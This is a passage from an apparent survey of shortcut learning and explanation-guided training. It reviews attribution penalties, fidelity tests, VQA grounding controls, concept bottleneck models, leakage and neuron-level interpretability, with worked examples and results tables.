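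The sufficiency objective produced most of the benefit from augmentation, mainly when the shortcut was a coloured square or a strongly correlated background. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and the benefits of the four objectives did not add up when they were combined. No objective made much difference when the shortcut was weak or absent. Several gains with random shortcuts came with losses on the ordinary test set, where using the shortcut helps.

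To find out which evidence the networks used, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on images that contained only the object or only the shortcut. The foreground preference is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}} .$$

A network that is right on 40% of object-only images and 90% of shortcut-only images has a foreground preference $\Phi$ of −50 points. Since $\Phi$ can rise even when both accuracies fall, each accuracy also has to be checked separately. When the shortcut was a coloured square, unguided ResNet18 networks were more accurate on shortcut-only images than on object-only images, even when the square had matched the class in only half of the training images. Sufficiency shifted the preference towards the object most reliably. Some of that shift may come from training on similar images, because the object-only test images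 have the same plain background as the copies used in training. That similarity is a less likely explanation for the better accuracy on complete images.

The changes in the heat maps depended on the method used to draw them. Importance mass rose clearly for three gradient-based methods, which are closely related to the attributions used in training. It rose less, and less consistently, for three methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes.

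The fidelity test also hides pixels. It removes them in order of attribution, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and records after each step whether the network still predicts the same class:

$$\text{fidelity score} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(b_k - a_k), \qquad w_k = \Bigl(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\Bigr)^3 .$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if the prediction still holds after $k$ steps of removing the most important pixels, and 0 otherwise, while $b_k$ is the same for the least important pixels. A faithful heat map scores high because the prediction fails early when the most important pixels are removed and late when the least important are. Early steps count most. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth 0.17.

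Guidance had no consistent effect on fidelity. Invariance and alignment improved it in some settings, mainly for gradient-based heat maps. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency improved ResNet18's accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six kinds of heat map. When the coloured square matched the class 95% of the time, the combined objective improved accuracy, foreground preference and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in the second case the heat map shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour did. An unguided network can score well on fidelity because its heat map correctly highlights the square it relies on.

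They interpret the results through Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. Agreement with a mask may be a reasonable sign that an ordinary network uses good evidence, but a much weaker sign after training has rewarded that agreement. The transformer results supported the same broad conclusions, though there was less room for improvement. However, the images were artificial, and the attribution constraints used only input gradients.

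### Gains that do not depend on the right advice

Even a gain in robustness does not prove that a network followed the expert. The best-known example comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image. The model can often guess the answer from the question alone because it has learned which answers are common. In the VQA-CP v2 dataset, the common answers differ between training and testing, which exposes this guessing.

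Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by training models to be more sensitive to image regions that people considered relevant. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with deliberately bad advice about which regions were relevant. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Regions marked as relevant | HINT | SCR |
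|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Those that people chose | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| The opposite of what people chose | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss worked by disrupting the model's memory of common answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to about 75% with human advice, and somewhat further with most of the bad advice. They then tried a penalty that uses no image regions and trains the model to give every answer a score of zero. Applied to 1% of the data, it reached 48.9% accuracy. On a dataset with the same common answers in training and testing, HINT and SCR reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

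The human advice had some effect on which image regions the models relied on. But even with it, only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

The same control exposed a problem with one of the methods for images when Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six methods of learning from corrected explanations in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. On Decoy MNIST, the contextual decomposition penalty raised accuracy almost as much with arbitrary masks (17.8 points) as with correct ones (18.2 points). Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty passed the check, raising accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks and 3.3 points with arbitrary ones.

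The combined method of Ying and colleagues also passed. On questions about computer-generated scenes, it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% when the common answers shifted. With random marks, accuracy fell to 33.3%. So not every method that uses attributions fails as HINT and SCR do, though this one also trains on altered inputs.

### Explanations and accuracy that move separately

In chest X-rays, better heat maps and better accuracy often did not occur together. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built two tasks in which a shortcut's correlation with the diagnosis reversed between training and testing. In the first task, detecting an enlarged heart, the shortcut was the hospital that took the image, and the masks excluded the image edges. In the second, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction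 in which the X-rays passed through the chest, and the masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

The table gives AUC and the overlap between heat map and mask, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Activation matching makes the network's internal response to an image resemble its response to a copy whose pixels outside the mask have been shuffled.

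| Training | AUC, heart | Overlap, heart | AUC, pneumonia | Overlap, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

On the pneumonia task, ordinary training did far worse than guessing because the shortcut now indicated the wrong label. Activation matching had the best AUC but the worst overlap. On the heart task, the shuffled copies gave the best AUC but improved overlap only modestly. However, AUC and overlap rose together in a synthetic task with a small box as the shortcut.

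When Viviano and colleagues removed the correlation from the pneumonia data, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76. The two gradient penalties barely lowered this (to 0.75), while activation matching lowered it to 0.60 and training on shuffled copies to 0.50. Methods that change the images more drastically can therefore substantially reduce performance when there is no shortcut to remove. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and the shifts large.

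Friedrich and colleagues improved a network's explanations on photographs of skin lesions without improving its accuracy. A penalty on Grad-CAM, a heat map computed from a late layer of the network, cut the activation on coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy was 88.4% before and after. The patches were part of the original photographs, so there was no matching patch-free version for comparison, and the unchanged accuracy does not show whether the network had stopped using them. The improvement was smaller when measured with other heat maps, from 33.2% to 11.9% with input gradients and from 63.6% to 34.7% with LIME.

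The opposite happened on Decoy MNIST. Ross and colleagues' penalty restored accuracy to 98.8%, the same as without the grey squares, yet the squares still had a LIME score of 32.1%. Someone judging the network by its LIME maps would have wrongly concluded that the correction had failed.

Ying and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They compared plausibility with accuracy over 4 million predictions, grouped by how faithful their explanations were. Among predictions with the most faithful explanations, about 90% were correct when the explanation agreed fully with the marked regions, and about 12.5% when it agreed least. Among those with the least faithful explanations, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the original argument, in which plausibility matters only if the first step holds. It also helps explain why their most accurate method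 could have lower average plausibility than ordinary training.

### Changing the irrelevant region instead of penalising it

Rationale-based augmentation can be much more aggressive than adding plain copies. At each training step, Heo and colleagues search for the change to the irrelevant region that most increases the network's error, then train the network to be correct despite it. The table shows accuracy in percent on the worst group of examples. The plant task is to recognise diseased leaves, and the test images have a constant colour in place of the original background.

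| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise in the irrelevant region | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Worst-case changes beat the gradient penalty on all three tasks, and random noise did worse on all three. Heo and colleagues explain the weakness of noise with a linear model. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label in training, and the one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best weight on the relevant feature is then

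$$\frac{K}{K + D}.$$

With $K = 10$, the relevant feature gets 91% of the total weight if there is one irrelevant feature, but only 1% if there are 990. When the model averages 990 noisy copies, most of the noise cancels, so the average predicts the label better than the relevant feature does. An irrelevant region of an image can easily have that many pixels.

The gradient penalty and worst-case changes seem to fix different problems, which would explain the jump to 95.8% on Decoy MNIST. The penalty reduced the decoy's total influence, and the changes preserved the network's response to the digit. So an attribution penalty may be worth adding even where it does poorly by itself.

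### Replies in defence of attribution penalties

One reply is that the advice itself was often wrong. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, examined a dataset in which models receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw image. Only 30% of the training questions included all the information needed to answer them. More than half of the objects marked as relevant were irrelevant, because the usual procedure for marking them checks where an object is but not what it is.

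Reich and Schultz supplied the missing information during training and tested on questions with complete inputs. When the common answers differed between training and testing, the gain from VisFIS was then 6.3 points, compared with 1.7 points with the original training inputs and marks. Replacing location-based marks with correct ones accounted for 2.4 of those points, which suggests that it matters whether the marks are correct. For HINT and SCR, the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues had criticised, correct marks added less than one point.

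Better attributions might also help. Rao and colleagues include experiments on B-cos networks, in which each prediction is an exact sum of contributions from the pixels, so no approximate explanation is needed. But the weights behind those contributions depend on the whole image, so a background could still affect the answer by changing the weights on the bird's pixels. Ying and colleagues tried several more elaborate attributions during training, including an estimate of Shapley values, but plain gradients worked best.

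The low averages in the 2026 study include settings where there was little to correct. Augmentation had its largest advantage there when a mask could separate the shortcut from the object. Isolating the clothing with a mask does not remove a tint that covers the clothing too. Attribution constraints were more competitive with tints, though their gains were still small. The pneumonia task has a similar difficulty, because the direction of the X-rays changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the edges.

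The ranking of the objectives may depend on the kind of input. When Ying and colleagues tested the objectives one at a time, alignment raised accuracy under the shift by 4.8 points and sufficiency raised it by 4.1. Their features were detected objects, and an image has far fewer objects than pixels, so aligning attributions with objects may leave a network fewer ways to satisfy the loss without changing its decisions.

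### Tests of the decision rule

A test of whether the rule has changed has to alter the evidence and observe the predictions. Several of the studies did this in ways that others could copy:

- Break the link between shortcut and label in otherwise similar images. A network that has dropped the shortcut should keep its accuracy, while one with only a better heat map should fail as before.
- Present the intended evidence and the shortcut separately, preferably in a format that none of the training methods used.
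- Repeat the training with random or reversed rationales. If the gain remains, the expert's knowledge did not cause it.
- Use the same masks to alter the training images. If that works as well, the attribution penalty is unnecessary.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) adds a test on new images that share only the intended rule with the training images. Tao and Shokri trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. The test images contained only a triangle or a circle. With 100 balanced training images, ordinary networks were right 62.3% of the time, networks with a gradient penalty 60.6%, and networks trained with Tao and Shokri's method 81.3%. Their method alternates between learning the labels and making the network's internal features resemble those it computes from the marked region alone.

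Tests on altered versions of the original data are a poor substitute for data in which the shortcut has changed. For about 100 models, Ying and colleagues measured accuracy on the important regions alone, stability when unimportant regions changed, and confidence when only unimportant regions remained. They then tried to predict each model's accuracy after the common answers shifted. Ordinary accuracy alone correlated with this at 0.863, and adding the three measures did not improve the prediction (0.852).

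## What a concept is and how a network is given one

A concept is a function of the input that a person can name. For example, "red beak" takes a photograph and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is that the bird has a red beak. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) write this function as $g_i(x)$, the probability that input $x$ belongs to concept $i$. An expert who wants a network to use the colour of a beak, and not its shape, can refer to that property with a concept but not with a mask. The concept also represents the property inside the network.

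A concept such as "red beak" differs from an input feature such as a pixel, because no single pixel shows a red beak. In a table, a feature can also be a concept, because a column such as "age" already has a name. The same term can be a concept or a class label, depending on the model's task. "Bone spur" is a concept in a model that grades arthritis, but a label in a model that only detects bone spurs. Like a concept, an unnamed unit inside a network is a function of the input, but it becomes a concept only when someone finds a name that fits its behaviour.

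A concept's name alone doesn't determine which function a network learns. Barbiero and colleagues formally define a concept as a set of descriptions and a set of objects, where the objects are all those that fit the descriptions and the descriptions are all those that hold for every one of the objects. If every red-beaked bird in a collection also has webbed feet, "red beak" alone fails the second condition, and the smallest concept that includes it is "red beak and webbed feet". A network trained on that collection to recognize "red beak" could learn either one, because both pick out the same birds.

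### Labels, borrowed networks and fitted directions

The most direct way to get concepts is to have people label them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses two datasets labelled this way. One has 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, which radiologists graded for ten properties such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. The other has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings.

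A network trained on a related task can supply concepts when the images have no labels. A developer can train a beak-colour classifier on another collection and apply it to the new photographs, or use a large pretrained model that matches images with text to score each photograph against the words "red beak". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that the second approach works only if words can express the concept and the pretrained model covers the field, which may not be true of specialised tasks. A concept taken from another network can also carry over shortcuts that the network learned from its training data.

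A third source is the network that is already doing the task. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe how to find a concept direction in its activations, the numbers that one of its layers computes from an input. Someone collects examples with the concept ($t_j = 1$) and without it ($t_j = 0$), runs them through the network, and fits a linear classifier to the activations $a(x_j)$:

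$$\min_{v,\,b}\ \sum_j L\bigl(t_j,\ v\cdot a(x_j) + b\bigr),$$

where $L$ is a classification loss. The weight vector $v$ is the concept direction, and $v\cdot a(x)$ scores how strongly the concept is present in a new input.

The examples determine what the direction means. Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to red beaks and one that responds to snow. If the examples with and without red beaks differ only on the first unit, the direction is $(1, 0)$. If all the red-beaked birds also stand in snow, so that the examples differ equally on both units, a typical fit gives $(1, 1)$, and half of the "red beak" score comes from snow.

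The direction also makes it possible to measure whether the network uses the concept. If a small step along $v$ raises the score of a class, the concept counts towards that class on that example. The TCAV score is the share of the class's training examples for which this happens, and users compare it with the scores of directions fitted to random examples. In an experiment that Yeh and colleagues recount, 50 people had to judge whether a network recognised pictures by the object or by a caption printed on the image. With heat maps 52% judged correctly, about what guessing would give, but with TCAV scores almost everyone did. (The training penalties that use such directions come later.)

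A network may not contain a good direction for the concept the expert wants. Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of bird-recognition networks that hadn't been trained to predict attributes, and got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for networks that had. Even when a direction detects a concept well, a developer may not be able to change that concept alone by moving activations along it.

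### Units that someone names afterwards

The remaining source needs no list of concepts beforehand. A person or another AI model looks at the inputs that most strongly activate an internal unit and tries to name what they share. For years many researchers thought single neurons were poor candidates for this. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) called many neurons "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts using the same neurons.

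Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a layer's activations using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. They hoped that each new unit would have one meaning.

Several studies in 2026 questioned whether the second network is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons describe its computations as sparsely as autoencoder units do. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of one open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of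 the apparent mixing to neurons taking on broader meanings. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. That may well be one job, but an expert who wanted the concept "Titanic" would have to choose a threshold below which to ignore the neuron's activation.

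In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more detailed evidence from a second model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks (parts of the network that process only some of the text), its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, which a judge model used to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a passage about the *Titanic* is easier to tell from a recipe than from a passage about another ship. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

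*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is good evidence that neurons don't pack concepts together arbitrarily, but a concept in the sense used here must also correctly indicate when a property is present. One of the paper's examples is a neuron that adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is consistent, but it would be a bad detector of Gospel authors because it also responds to the tool.

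In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how well neurons detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes a different part of the case. Across 23 open models, larger models needed more neurons to keep the loss within the same 2.9%, although those neurons were a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token (a word or piece of a word) in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. An expert could hardly review that many for one prediction, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. The post did not test the 90% figure.

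Neurons now seem a reasonable place to look for concepts that nobody thought to list. If someone already knows the concept and has labelled examples, training a detector on those examples usually works better than searching neurons.

### The concept bottleneck model

A network can represent concepts without using them to make its predictions. Koh and colleagues prevent this with a concept bottleneck model, which consists of two maps. The first, $g$, turns an input $x$ into $k$ concept scores $\hat c = g(x)$. The second, $f$, turns those scores into a prediction, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. The input can influence the prediction only through the concept scores. To build one from an ordinary network, a developer resizes one layer to $k$ units and adds a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's label. Only the training data need concept labels, because after training the model predicts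 the concepts itself.

There are three ways to train the two maps:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels, and fits $f$ to predict the outcome from the true concepts. In use, $f$ receives predicted concepts, which it has never met before.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces, so $f$ can adapt to its mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. A small $\lambda$ lets $g$ bend the concepts in whatever way helps the prediction.

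The table gives Koh and colleagues' results. The arthritis error is the root mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 3. For the last column, each species appeared against its own type of background in the training photographs, and the backgrounds were swapped between species in the test photographs.

| Training | Arthritis grade, error | Bird species, error | Bird species, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
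| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on the ordinary bird photographs. It improved accuracy considerably when the backgrounds changed. Several species share each attribute, so birds with black wings appear against many kinds of background, and the background predicts wing color less well than it predicts species. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to have this effect.

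A bottleneck also lets an expert correct the model while it is in use. If the model misses a bone spur, a radiologist can overwrite that score, and $f$ computes a new prediction. In a simulation that used the existing labels as corrections, fixing two of the ten concepts cut the arthritis error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best when all ten were corrected, since $f$ then received the kind of input it had trained on. With joint training and a very small $\lambda$, correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse.

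The simulated bird corrections also helped, but they overstate the method's benefit. They assumed an expert who never makes mistakes, and because of the majority vote, a correction gave the species' typical wing colour, which was not necessarily that of the bird in the photograph.

### Three bird concepts and a linear last layer

Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a northern cardinal, a bird with a red beak and a crest. It has three concepts, and its last layer is linear:

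$$z = 2\,c_{\text{beak}} + 3\,c_{\text{crest}} - 4\,c_{\text{webbed}} - 2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The photograph shows a cardinal with its crest flattened, and the concept predictor gives "crest" a score of 0.2. The expert recognises the crest and changes the score to 1.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted score | Attribution | Score after correction | Attribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
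| Red beak | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Crest | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Webbed feet | −4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |
| Total $z$ | | | 0.0 | | 2.4 |
| Probability of a cardinal | | | 0.50 | | 0.92 |

Each attribution is weight times score. The correction changes $z$ by the weight times the change in the score, $3 \times (1 - 0.2) = 2.4$, and leaves the other attributions unchanged. The expert can therefore work out beforehand which mistakes matter. For example, correcting the beak score from 0.9 to 1 would add only 0.2 to $z$.

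These attributions compare each concept with its complete absence, so the attribution for the bird's lack of webbed feet is close to zero. If the comparison were with an average training bird instead, the lack of webbed feet would count in favour of a cardinal. For example, if half of the training birds had webbed feet, the attribution would be $-4 \times (0.1 - 0.5) = 1.6$.

The linear last layer restores two properties that deep networks had lost. First, the rate at which $z$ changes with a concept is that concept's weight, which is the same for every photograph. Second, training can no longer freely shrink one layer's weights while enlarging the next layer's, because the concept labels fix the scale of each score at 0 for absent and 1 for present. An expert can object to a weight, as the doctors did to the one on asthma, and a developer can put a penalty such as EYE on the weights.

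Koh and colleagues' bird model had a linear last layer of this kind, with one weight for each pairing of its 112 attributes and 200 species. An expert has to compare these weights between species, because adding the same amount to every species' "red beak" weight changes no prediction. The layer also received unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so the scale was less certain. To mark an attribute as present, Koh and colleagues had to set its score to the 95th percentile of its scores in the training data. A linear last layer may also make corrections less useful. On the X-rays, corrections helped less with a linear last layer than with a small nonlinear network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

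All of this concerns $f$. The concept predictor $g$ is still a deep network, and the weight of 2 on "red beak" doesn't show whether $g$ predicts that concept from the beak or from the snow. Even the bottleneck models misidentified about half of the birds on swapped backgrounds, and they got about 7% of the attributes wrong, twice the rate on ordinary photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier work with heat maps which found that accurate concept predictors do not necessarily rely on the parts of the image that show the concept. Even when experts give feedback on concepts instead of pixels, someone still has to check how the network predicts the concepts from the pixels.

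### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A bottleneck can only be as accurate as its concepts allow. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Three properties are independently present or absent with equal probability, and the label is 1 if at least two are present. Suppose the expert names only two of the properties. These two agree half the time, and then they determine the label. When they disagree, the label depends entirely on the missing property, so the model can only guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, and the best possible AUC is 0.875, which a network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached.

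Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how complete a set of concepts is with the ratio

$$\frac{I(y;\,c)}{I(y;\,c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The ratio is 1 if the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the label, and 0 if they contain nothing about it. In the example it is 0.5. A single missing concept can do more damage than that. Yeh and colleagues consider a label that depends on whether the number of present concepts is odd or even. All the concepts together determine it, but with any one of them missing, the rest are no better than a coin toss.

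Espinosa Zarlenga says that concept lists are normally incomplete because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. When Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of attributes in a bird model, missing attributes hurt most under training schemes, such as independent training, that keep other information about the species out of the concept scores.

### Leakage

In Mahinpei and colleagues' example, a jointly trained bottleneck with only two concepts should have had an AUC of at most 0.875, but it reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the third property with an AUC of about 0.75. This is leakage, where a concept score contains information about the label that the concept itself does not.

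Havasi and colleagues explain it with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. Suppose $g$ gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for a tail, and dogs the reverse. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the true concepts cannot separate the two animals. But if $f$ computes

$$100 \times (\text{fur} - \text{tail}),$$

it gets 2 for every cat and −2 for every dog. Now an expert looks at a dog, confirms that it has fur, and sets that score to 1. The result becomes $100 \times (1 - 0.95) = 5$, and the model changes its correct answer to "cat". The explanation is no better, since it would credit "fur" with a decision that fur could not have settled.

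Joint training encourages such codes, but leakage can occur without it. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a concept predictor to recognise the digits 4 and 5, using images that contained neither, and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The score for "is a 4", such as 0.02 or 0.04, depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance differs between digits.

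*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;\,y) - I(c_i;\,y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat c_i$ the predicted score and $H(y)$ the total uncertainty about the label. In the three-property example, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty and the true value of one concept removes 0.19 bits. If the predicted score removed 0.30, the leakage would be 0.11.

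*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage scores of 0.05 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.10 and 0.11 for two designs with richer concept representations. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

Another test, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels then contain no information about the outcome, so a model that still predicts well must be getting information some other way. A label-free bottleneck, whose concepts come from a pretrained model, leaked strongly in these experiments.

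### Whether to remove it

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches $f$ removes the code, because cats and dogs then both get 1 for fur and 1 for a tail. It also removes the extra accuracy, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this trade-off. Rounded scores can still carry unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about an image of a digit. Making the scores uncorrelated doesn't solve the problem either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

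Havasi and colleagues keep the yes-or-no concepts and try to recover the lost accuracy without leakage. Their predictor handles concepts one after another and uses the earlier answers, so it can learn that an animal with fur does not have scales. They also add a separate channel for concepts that nobody has listed, an idea developed further in concept credible models. They report that with these changes, models with yes-or-no concepts predict about as well as leaky ones and respond much better to corrections.

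Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the goal of eliminating leakage. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without any leakage has to be inaccurate, and its concepts still don't account for everything that determines the label. Users need a model that is accurate and improves when they correct it, and training can aim for that directly by also minimising the prediction loss with all concepts set to their true values. In the cats and dogs example, such training would penalise a model that relabelled a dog as a cat after a user set a concept to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage that is compatible with these aims "benign".

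The argument is persuasive when users mainly want accurate predictions and useful corrections, but weaker when the purpose is to control which evidence the model uses. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that leakage may let the model use shortcuts and sets that concern aside as a problem of deep networks in general. But if the score for "bone spur" also encodes which hospital took the X-ray, a radiologist who approves the weight on bone spurs unknowingly approves using the hospital as evidence.

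### Experts who edit the concepts themselves

One way to avoid hidden content is to let experts define the concepts. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) does this for medical records, where each column counts how often a code, such as a diagnosis or a drug, appears for a patient. A concept is a list of codes, and it is present if the patient has at least one of them. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the concepts.

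The expert starts each list with one code, for instance "generalized anxiety" for the concept "anxiety". The algorithm then proposes further codes, one at a time, and the expert accepts or rejects each. To choose a proposal, the algorithm estimates how much the code would improve the predictions and how likely the expert is to accept it, based on earlier answers about codes that occur in the same patients. The drug lorazepam and "other insomnia" might both improve the predictions, but while a clinician might accept lorazepam, they would reject "other insomnia" because insomnia is not anxiety. After each accepted change, the algorithm refits the regression.

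The expert approves every part of the final definition, and the concept is computed from the record without a deep network. Lage and Doshi-Velez report that the method recovered the intended definitions with much less feedback than labelling patients one by one, at similar accuracy, though the feedback came from simulated users. The method needs columns with meaningful names, so it doesn't help with photographs.

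An expert can at least delete the concepts a network computes that should not affect its prediction. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention*, argue that deletion is not enough when the concepts are incomplete or entangled. Suppose an expert removes "water in the background" from a model that recognises water birds. If $g$ learned "webbed feet" from photographs in which such feet nearly always appeared near water, the score for webbed feet may still rise when water is present, so the model would still use the background through that score.

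Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after the expert has removed the unwanted concepts. It uses a rebalanced dataset in which those concepts should no longer predict the label. In the example, rebalancing could mean giving more weight to the few water birds photographed on land. The dataset must contain some such exceptions for this to work. Enouen and Galhotra report that CBDebug clearly outperformed earlier concept-based methods when the mix of groups in the data changed.

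## Concept credible models

A concept bottleneck model predicts only from the concepts it is given, so it misses any relevant evidence those concepts leave out. A second channel with access to the whole input would recover that evidence, but it could also learn a shortcut. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang and colleagues add such a channel and try to limit it to what the known concepts can't explain. They call the result a concept credible model.

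The expert needs to know some concepts that are free of the shortcut, but does not need to know the shortcut itself. The second channel is for evidence that experts tend to overlook. In one earlier study, a model learned to recognise flare-ups of chronic lung disease partly from a "saber-sheath trachea", a windpipe narrowed from side to side. According to Wang and colleagues, if clinicians were asked to list relevant features, most would name overinflated lungs but not the narrowed windpipe.

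### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a shortcut

Suppose a model grades arthritis from knee X-rays. The label $Y$ is the severity of the disease, and the image $X$ contains three kinds of information about it:

- $C$, the known concepts, such as bone spurs.
- $U$, the unknown concepts, which are relevant signs that nobody has listed.
- $S$, the shortcut, such as the type of scanner. Patients who have trouble moving may be more likely to get a mobile scanner, so the scanner type predicts severity in the training data.

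In Wang and colleagues' causal graph, $C$ and $U$ have a stable relation to $Y$. $S$ changes only the irrelevant part of the image. It is correlated with $C$ and $U$ during training, but that correlation can disappear once the model is deployed.

They make two assumptions. A1 is that $S$ does not affect $C$. $X(s)$ is the image as it would have been with the shortcut set to $s$ and everything else unchanged, and its concept scores must be the same for every $s$. For example, using a different scanner would not change the score for bone spurs, although the score may still be correlated with the scanner type.

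Under A2, $S$ adds no information about $Y$ once $C$ is known, written $Y \perp S \mid C$. Given the listed findings, knowing the scanner type would not improve the estimate of severity.

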